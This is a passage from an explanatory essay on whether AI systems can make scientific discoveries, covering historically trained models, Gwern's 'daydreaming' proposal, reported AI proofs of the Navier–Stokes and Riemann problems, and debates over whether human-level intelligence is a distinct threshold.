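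It is also hard to keep later knowledge out of the training data. Talkie's answers correctly identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and include details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, because documents with wrong dates or later footnotes got through the filters. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from their texts, but still think it is difficult to eliminate every leak. A single modern introduction to an old physics book could spoil a test of discovery. Teaching a historical model to converse can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to rate talkie's answers, and acknowledge that this inevitably shaped talkie's behaviour.

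The clearest sign so far of ability beyond the training text is in programming. Levine and colleagues showed their historical models a few examples of Python, a language that first appeared in 1991, and asked for new programs. Most attempts failed, and the correct ones were single lines or small changes to the examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of how to undo an operation, which could be learned from old mathematics books. Levine and colleagues raise Hassabis's question about relativity but do not report putting it to talkie.

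*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) notes that a project called Machina Mirabilis recently attempted the 1911 test, and it recommends a second kind of test that avoids leaks altogether. Researchers can invent an artificial world with its own hidden laws, which no existing text can contain, and ask a system to find a simple theory of it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses this approach with current models. It divides a physicist's work into four steps and tests each separately: finding a regularity, putting it in a form that others can apply, making predictions, and reviewing the result.

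Invented worlds and historical models could also help explain a failure in real physics. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests that if systems learned to find theories in both settings but still produced nothing comparable to relativity today, the obstacle might lie in physics. The remaining theories may be too complicated to find, or testing them may require experiments that people can't afford.

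## Has broad knowledge led AI systems to new discoveries?

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models had memorised nearly everything people had written but hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* quotes a version in which Patel adds that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice when two things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure there. Swanson found his fish-oil treatment in much the same way, and if the argument from breadth is right, models should be good at making such connections.

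Patel got no good answers for some time. In 2026, however, models produced many new mathematical results, some of which outsiders have now checked. How much these results support the argument from breadth depends on how the models got them.

### Why might a model not notice?

The economist Tyler Cowen joked in 2023 that models had probably made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". He later wrote that this had become less clear. The experiments with two-step questions showed that asking does help. But anyone who knows enough to ask whether fish oil treats Raynaud's syndrome has already made most of the discovery. If someone asks more broadly which treatments doctors have overlooked, the model has to find the connection itself.

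In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues that models lack two things that people have. First, a model's weights stay fixed after training, so it can't learn from its own thinking. He knows of nobody with amnesia for new events who ever produced a major new idea. Second, a model works only when someone gives it a task, whereas people's minds keep wandering. Someone in the bath may have an idea about a problem she put aside weeks ago. Gwern suspects this is linked to the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become active when a person isn't concentrating on anything.

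He proposes a "daydreaming" loop that would give models something similar:

1. A program picks two pieces of text at random from a store of what the system knows.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as a shared structure, a contradiction, or a way to combine them to solve a problem.
3. A second prompt has a model act as a critic and score the idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
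4. The program adds the best ideas to the store, so that later rounds can combine them with other things.

The last step lets the loop eventually combine three or more facts, and its stock of material grows much as it does in Weitzman's model. Gwern expects almost every pair to be useless. He guesses from a rough comparison with the human brain that daydreaming might cost up to 20 times as much as a model's ordinary work. Few customers would pay that for an occasional insight, so he thinks AI companies might run the loop themselves and train cheaper models on what it finds.

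The loop works only if judging an idea is easier than coming up with it. That is true of puns, which are one of Gwern's examples, but much less so of medical treatments. Errors also build up, because a loop that tries millions of pairs will find many bad ideas that the critic mistakenly rates highly, then store them and build on them. Gwern recognises the danger and asks whether the ideas would need outside review.

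Slashdot's *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says* (2025) reports a more basic objection from Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face. He thinks current models only fill in the gaps between known facts, which he calls "manifold filling". In his view, a scientific breakthrough requires a system that questions its training data and asks things nobody expected, but developers have produced obedient assistants. Gwern's loop wouldn't satisfy him, since it starts from stored facts and might give a low score to any idea that contradicted them. One Slashdot reader replied that most human inventions also combine existing techniques.

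If Cowen's joke was right, models should make discoveries when people ask them to. Wolf's view instead implies that they may find old results and combine known ones but should fail to form new concepts.

### Finding forgotten results

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős, another mathematician. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems listed there as open. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, and the executive withdrew the claim.

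It was still useful work. Two mathematicians may describe the same problem in different terms, so a keyword search for one version can miss a paper on the other. A model that has read widely may recognise the problem in both forms. The success here probably came mainly from broad knowledge, with help from web search, but the mathematics was old.

A later OpenAI model did solve an Erdős problem. CryptoRank's *OpenAI says its reasoning model solved an 80-year-old math problem* reports that the model disproved a 1946 geometry conjecture by finding a construction that beat the traditional square grids. Bloom was one of three mathematicians who confirmed the proof.

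### Combining known results

The clearest medical success came before ChatGPT. In early 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI looked for an approved drug that might treat Covid-19 by searching a large database of relationships that software had extracted from medical papers and other sources. They chose baricitinib, an arthritis drug that seemed likely to reduce inflammation and might also make it harder for the virus to enter cells. In a British trial with more than 8,000 hospital patients, 12 per cent of those who received it died within four weeks, compared with 14 per cent of the others. The software covered far more literature than the researchers could have read, but they chose the question, and only trials could show that the drug worked.

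Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, automates more of this process. A scientist describes a research goal, and AI agents search the literature, propose hypotheses and criticise one another's proposals. The system then compares the hypotheses in pairs and refines the winners. Genewein and colleagues list its search for new uses of existing drugs among recent AI achievements. Some of the drugs it suggested for leukaemia slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory, but many drugs that do this fail to help patients.

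The co-scientist's best-known result concerned how certain pieces of DNA spread to so many species of bacteria, a question that the microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had studied for years. The team had found, but not yet published, that the DNA uses tails taken from different viruses. The co-scientist produced the same explanation in two days and ranked it first. New Scientist then reported that the system had been working with a 2023 paper by the same team, which described how this DNA takes tails from viruses. Penadés said that all the pieces of the answer were already in print and that the system had put them together. The system did combine published results, but they were closely related and a specialist had pointed it towards them.

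A similar dispute followed Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed something new, but it relied on the specialists' findings as well as its general knowledge.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

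The strongest evidence comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid of constant density, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force, such as stirring. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. No real fluid can do so, and if the equations allow it, they stop being a good description at that point. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a prize of $1 million.

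OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a smooth force acting on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. This counts as a solution because the official rules allow an outside force. It is still unknown whether a fluid can break down without one.

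OpenAI used groups of agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it. OpenAI also gave them easier problems, including a version with no viscosity and no outside force, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result to build on. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used another AI tool to collect and share each group's best ideas.

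The successful group had around 10,000 agents working at the same time and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. If every agent had worked the whole time, the total would be 880,000 hours, or about 500 years of full-time work for one person. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing cost $6 million to $10 million.

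GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The code compiled without errors, and NPR reports that mathematicians therefore generally accept the result. But according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof differs from the one in OpenAI's 166-page paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the theorem is true than that the paper's proof is correct.

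The agents were not far ahead of people. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the problem with AI tools and had already solved a related one. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it later connected the rumour with Alpöge. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more about the pair's approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

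### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, organised into 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, fewer than one in ten problems led to results that OpenAI thought worth publishing. The claimed results include a solution to the free group factor problem, which mathematicians have been trying to solve since the 1940s.

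Most of these results needed far less computing than Navier–Stokes. According to the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, OpenAI said that nearly all of them came from a single instruction to a single agent, although some took several attempts. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's top subscription. The manuscripts also draw heavily on published work. For example, 37 of them cite the algebraic geometer Osamu Fujino a total of 120 times.

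The manuscripts vary in quality. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements and citations.

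By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will have errors, possibly serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That list might show whether the model does best on problems that connect distant fields, which would help test the argument from breadth.

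In 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said his own research became simpler after OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. But he said nobody had yet checked the proof, and he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It released the model's proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions and its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how quickly computers can solve certain problems. The third result is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is logically sound. OpenAI has kept that proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it.

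### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it may be the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^{s}}$$

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no finite value. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers. Riemann proposed that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, which would mean that the prime numbers are spread as evenly as they can be.

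The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. A day after it appeared, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in it. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

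Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. He ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but ordinary proof checkers accepted the proof.

The proof also settles one of OpenAI's October claims, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This claim follows from the Riemann hypothesis, whether or not OpenAI's own argument for it is correct.

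Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar result in a simpler branch of mathematics that closely parallels the whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Stepanov used a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced that technique with a series of mathematical transformations, and Claude calculated how long the series had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps. But he has not released his prompts or computing budget, so Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* concludes that it is still unclear who did what.

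Adapting a method from one branch of mathematics to another is the kind of discovery that the argument from breadth predicts. Here, though, number theorists had known for about a century that the two branches were similar, and a human expert chose to use that similarity. Number theorists hadn't known how to make the method work for whole numbers.

### Has any system formed a new concept?

According to the abstraction barrier hypothesis, systems trained on human work can extend human concepts but can't add new ones. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told the Financial Times that the Riemann proof was largely a victory for human mathematics because it uses structures that people created. Almost every proof by a human mathematician also uses such structures, so their use doesn't show that the Riemann proof contains nothing new.

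New concepts are hard to find in proofs that people can't follow. When Alpöge asked Claude to write out the Riemann proof in words, it produced 250,000 pages that he called unreadable, and he says he doesn't yet understand all of the mathematics. James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Lean can confirm that one line follows from another, but it can't identify an idea that would be useful elsewhere. Mathematicians usually learn whether an idea is useful elsewhere by working with it for years.

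People also disagree about what would count as a new concept. One reader of the blogger Andy Masley suggested removing every mention of negative numbers from a model's training data and testing whether the model could invent them. Another pointed out that people developed negative numbers from existing ideas about subtraction, debt and zero. If that makes negative numbers a combination of older ideas, then combining ideas and forming concepts differ only in degree. Wolf would then have to say how far from its training data a system must get for him to count the result as a breakthrough.

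### Did breadth do the work?

A proper test would give the same amount of computing to two models that differed only in how many fields their knowledge covered. Nobody seems to have done this for any of these discoveries. GPT-4 had very broad knowledge in 2023 but produced nothing comparable, which suggests that breadth alone wasn't enough. Later models have more knowledge, but they are also much better at long chains of reasoning, and developers spend far more computing on each problem and can check many of the answers with software. Breadth may still have been necessary, since a system with no knowledge of Stepanov's method could not have adapted it.

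Having a definite problem also makes the search much cheaper. NPR estimates that OpenAI spent $15 million to $20 million on all the Millennium problems and other targets it tried in September, for which its agents wrote about 300 billion word fragments. Suppose that a daydreaming system wrote 1,000 fragments about each of the 500 billion pairs that a million facts can form. At the same price, it would cost

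$$\frac{500 \times 10^{12}}{300 \times 10^{9}} \times \$15\text{–}20\ \text{million} \approx \$25\text{–}33\ \text{billion}$$

Gwern's loop would try only a sample of the pairs, and a cheaper model could do the first round of sorting. Most of the money would still go to pairs whose two items are unrelated.

Automatic checking seems to matter at least as much. Apart from the work on drugs, all the achievements that Genewein and colleagues list are in mathematics, algorithms, chip design or software, where a computer can do much of the checking. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) looked at work that is harder to judge in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers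 had a similar outcome. The agents had trouble with the part of research that no program could check, though two papers are a very small sample and the original authors may have preferred their own approach.

Patel's question therefore has a different answer in mathematics than in medicine. In mathematics, models have clearly made discoveries, at least when people gave them a problem. They may also have started to find their own problems. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of some of the questions answered in the manuscripts, because the questions are so specialised or contradict what experts believed. These mathematicians suspect the model chose the questions itself, but OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. If they are right, the model can already do some of what Gwern thought was missing.

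Patel's own example was a cure that a well-read person would notice, and his question still applies to discoveries of that kind. There seems to be no published case in which a language model proposed a treatment without anyone asking about the disease, and a clinical trial then showed that it worked. Models could probably suggest thousands of such treatments in a week, but testing fish oil on 32 people took 12 weeks.

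## Is human level a distinct threshold?

AI systems are above human level at some tasks and below it at others. They have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but leading models still get some simple questions about pictures wrong. People often describe AI progress as a climb from narrow AI to human-level AI and then to superintelligence, with human level as a stage every system must pass through. If that is right, we should be able to tell when a system reaches human level, and something important should change when it does.

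### A scale of intelligence with no human mark

Genewein and colleagues base their view of intelligence as a continuum on the Legg–Hutter score, which comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by their coauthors Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter compared many psychologists' definitions and concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be a game, a puzzle or a job, as long as it responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The score adds up the agent's expected rewards in all computable environments, with more weight for simpler ones. Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight, so an environment that takes 10 more bits counts about a thousandth as much.

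An agent that acts at random scores close to the bottom. Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complicated environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. Remembering more of the past and planning ahead each raise the score further. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, scores highest, but no computer could run it.

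Legg and Hutter's scale has no point that marks human level, and they didn't know where a person would fall on it. They suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

No procedure can find the shortest program for every environment, so a practical test has to approximate the score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to do this by running simple agents on a random sample of environments. Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on making decisions in many environments but rejects this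 justification. Someone choosing a system to run a hospital would care far more about its performance in one very complicated environment than in millions of simple ones.

A continuous scale can still have an important point on it, such as the temperature at which water boils. The Legg–Hutter measure shows only that human level isn't special by definition, so anyone who thinks it is special has to say what changes at that level.

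### Is there a single line at all?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea of a single scale for general intelligence. Scoring a system on such a scale requires dividing all possible tasks into types and deciding how much each type counts, and they argue that equally reasonable choices might give the same system very different scores. They also ask why people should be the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they can't spell, and people can't navigate by sonar as bats do.

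The philosopher Susan Schneider calls chatbots "savant systems" because they combine superhuman skills with deficits that most adults don't have. She uses "strict AGI" for a system that behaves like a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks. Chatbots would have to lose some of their abilities to fit that description, so she thinks it is a mistake to expect strict AGI before superintelligence. People who wait for a machine that acts just like them may be unprepared when superintelligence arrives.

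Someone could reply that a system rising from below human level to above it must at some point match a person's overall level, even with a different mix of skills, just as hikers on different paths up a mountain all pass three-quarters of its height. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that intelligence, unlike a mountain, has no agreed summit, so it has no equivalent of the three-quarters mark.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a similar argument in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He thought the phrase "smarter than humans" was meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Squirrels, for instance, can remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which most people could not do. Kelly compared ranking intelligence on a single line to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top, and he expected AI to produce many new kinds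 of mind rather than one higher kind.

But a system that was better than every person at every task would be smarter than humans however we weighted the tasks, so the argument doesn't show that "smarter than humans" is always meaningless. The weights matter only when each side is better at some tasks. The criticism is therefore a serious problem for "human level", which describes systems with mixed strengths, and less of a problem for superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone will build a system that outperforms people at virtually everything, because they expect machines that work so differently from brains to keep some weaknesses.

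A single score can also be useful even if its weights are partly arbitrary. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with one number, called *g*. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found a similar pattern in language models, with many abilities rising together in models trained with more computing. One number may therefore be a fair way to compare models built in similar ways, but it is much less reliable for comparing a model with a person, whose strengths follow a different pattern.

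### An invented example with ten skills

Suppose that an AI system has ten skills, each measured in units above or below the human median. They start at +6, +5, +4, +3, +2, +1, 0, −1, −2 and −3, and all improve by one unit a year. These numbers are invented. After three years, the weakest and strongest skills are at

$$-3+3=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 6+3=9$$

The system is now at human level or better in all ten skills, and its strongest skill is 9 units above the median. If the best human is 4 units above the median in each skill, the system is already superhuman in five of them. Genewein and colleagues expect real AI to develop roughly this way. They write that current models are superhuman in many respects but not general enough, so the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks.

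The date of "human level" also depends on how we combine the skills. The average starts at +1.5, so it passed the human median a year and a half before the example begins. The weakest skill reaches the median three years after the example begins. Two people who agree about every skill could therefore disagree by four and a half years about when the system reached human level.

Even if its skills improve at different rates, the system will be superhuman at something by the time it is human-level at everything, as long as its strong skills don't get worse. If the strongest skill stopped improving, it would still be 6 units above the median when the weakest reached it. If developers concentrated on the weakest skill and improved it by three units a year, it would reach the median after one year, with the strongest at +7. If the weakest improved by only a tenth of a unit a year, it would take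 30 years, and the strongest could by then be at +36.

Some skills can't rise much above human level. Nobody can spell a word better than correctly, so a system that spells far better than most people can barely improve.

### Ten real abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 points is an AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on ability tests and which underlies most modern IQ tests.

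| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | 6 |
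| Speed on simple tasks | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **30** |

Reasoning gained seven points and three abilities gained nothing, whereas equal progress would have added three points to each ability. Four abilities started at zero, and two and a half years later their scores ranged from 0 to 7, so a model's current weaknesses are a poor guide to which ones will last.

The scores also can't show how far a model is above human level, because no ability can score more than 10 points. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, but a much stronger mathematician would get the same score. Both models also got full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic speed, though these are only three of the ten speed tests. On the reading test, a model that reads several books in a few seconds earns no more credit than one that reads at a normal human pace.

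Adding up the abilities can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 and still be unable to form lasting memories, so they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes penalising unevenness in the score itself, by varying an exponent p in the average. With each ability's score s written as a fraction of its maximum, the general formula is

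$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When p = 1, the overall score is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57 per cent and GPT-4 gets 27. When p = ½, GPT-5 gets 49 per cent and GPT-4 gets 15. As p approaches zero, both models' scores fall to zero because neither can store long-term memories. The same test results give different overall scores depending on how they are combined, which is Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point about weights.

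*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, notes that psychologists' theory fixes the ten areas of ability in advance, so a system can't pass by doing well only on the tasks that suit it. But it finds the definition unclear about whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't want workarounds to count as abilities either. For example, a model may seem to remember a project because its prompt includes every document about it. They call this a "capability contortion" and expect it to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. GPT-6 Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games relied partly on written notes, which look like another workaround. An employer might not care whether a model relies on notes, as long as they work. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues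 thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year, mainly because models couldn't learn continually and still made things up.

### Replacing a worker

The ten-skill example suggests that a system's abilities don't change dramatically when its last skill reaches human level, though the effects on people still could be dramatic. In his 2014 book, Bostrom accepts that machines already beat people at many narrow tasks, but argues that further "profound issues" arise only once machines have enough general intelligence to substitute for people in every area.

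Suppose that AI does a share f of a job almost instantly, and a person does the rest. The person can then do

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as much work as before. At 50 per cent automation, that is twice as much, at 90 per cent ten times, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Up to this point AI is helping the worker, and an employer who wants more output still needs people. At 100 per cent, the employer can get more output just by buying more computing. The last small improvement in ability can therefore make the difference between a very productive worker and no worker.

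However, this happens at a different time in each job, and it doesn't require human-level intelligence. Automatic telephone exchanges couldn't hold a conversation, but they replaced switchboard operators because engineers had redesigned the work so that a simple machine could do all of it. Conversely, a system could match people intellectually and still replace few of them. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and points out that using a computer is just one part of most jobs. Replacement also depends on price. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and say that such systems could come before or after AGI. The economy may therefore cross thousands of small thresholds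 over many years.

### Doing AI research

Another argument concerns a single job, AI research. While people do the research, progress depends on how many of them there are and how fast they work. If AI systems could do all of it, better systems would build still better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that this would cause an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

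Good's threshold was well above human level, though. In the passage Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". More recent versions of the argument need only a system that can do the work of AI researchers. Such a system might still be bad at most other things, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "Recursive AI", which does all AI research and development without human help, from AGI. The system doesn't need to match humans at everything, but it does need more than the average person's ability, since the average person can't design a neural network.

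AI can also affect AI research before taking it over completely. Genewein and colleagues think models are plausibly already improving their successors by producing and selecting training data, though the effects would arguably be largest with full automation. If AI takes over the work gradually, research may also speed up gradually, with no obvious starting point.

### The ability to explain

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people differ in kind from every other known thinking system. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He compares this with the universality of computers: given enough time and memory, a machine that can perform a small set of basic operations can run any program that any other digital computer can run. Deutsch thinks a superintelligence could similarly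 be faster than people and remember more, but couldn't understand anything that people couldn't in principle understand.

If he is right, there is a threshold, but it isn't the human median, since nearly everyone is past it, including people who would do badly on all the exams in this field. A system could outscore experts in hundreds of subjects without crossing it. This resembles the abstraction barrier hypothesis, according to which current systems can use human concepts but can't form new ones.

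But "in principle" ignores how long understanding would take. A home computer from the 1980s is universal too, and with enough extra memory it could run a modern weather forecast, but it would finish too late for the forecast to be useful. Someone reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to read Claude's 250,000-page version of the Riemann proof, even if every page were clear. For anyone who has to make a decision this year, an explanation that takes years to follow might as well be impossible to understand. Deutsch also offers no test that would show whether a particular machine had crossed the threshold.

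### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". He said people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, perhaps with Astra, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

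AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Both also had a commercial interest in the claim, which doesn't make it false but is a good reason to ask for evidence. Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with another 400,000 on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year.

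The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, compared Astra's published results with tests proposed since Turing's imitation game of 1950. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and some of the proposed tests hadn't been tried on Astra. The results it found were very uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes solution, which came from a more capable internal OpenAI model. Several systems may together have all the abilities of an AGI even if none of them is an AGI.

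Other tests set very different standards. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed ten tasks, and would treat success on eight of them as strong evidence of general intelligence. The ten include writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-quality discovery, which hardly any human could do. At the other extreme, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived several years ago. He argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of performance are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. On this view, AGI doesn't require human-level performance.

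Researchers who used the term AGI before AI companies adopted it are still doubtful about today's systems. Musser quotes Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Goertzel expects machines to surpass people eventually and calls human level "an arbitrary point". That fits the ten-skill example, but it also means his doubts about Astra are about particular missing abilities, which would matter whether or not anyone called it an AGI.

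By November, people were having the same argument about superintelligence. After Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that his post didn't name a model or give specific evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there was still no "level 5" self-driving car, although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

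LeCun's comparison is unfair in one respect, because Level 5 means driving without help in all conditions, which a 17-year-old with 20 hours' practice can't do safely either. In February, Chilson and Schwitzgebel had warned against inferring broad ability from one brilliant success, or a lack of it from a few odd failures. But if superintelligence means outperforming people in virtually all domains, no single proof can establish it, while a large domain in which people are still better can rule it out.

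## How wide is the range of human ability, and how long has AI taken to cross it?

How suddenly AI overtakes people at a task depends partly on how wide the range of ability is between a beginner and a world champion. If the range is narrow, an AI system could go from poor to unbeatable before anyone had adjusted to it, whereas a wide range should mean years in which systems are useful but still worse than the best people. Some writers have tried to estimate the range by comparing brains, while others have looked up how long AI took to cross it at particular tasks.

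### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a narrow range in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on Read the Sequences. He argues that people picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they deal only with other humans in everyday life. On his longer line, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the low end, with the last two very close together. Both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein's brain may differ only by minor genetic adjustments. Either man differs far more in design from a chimpanzee.

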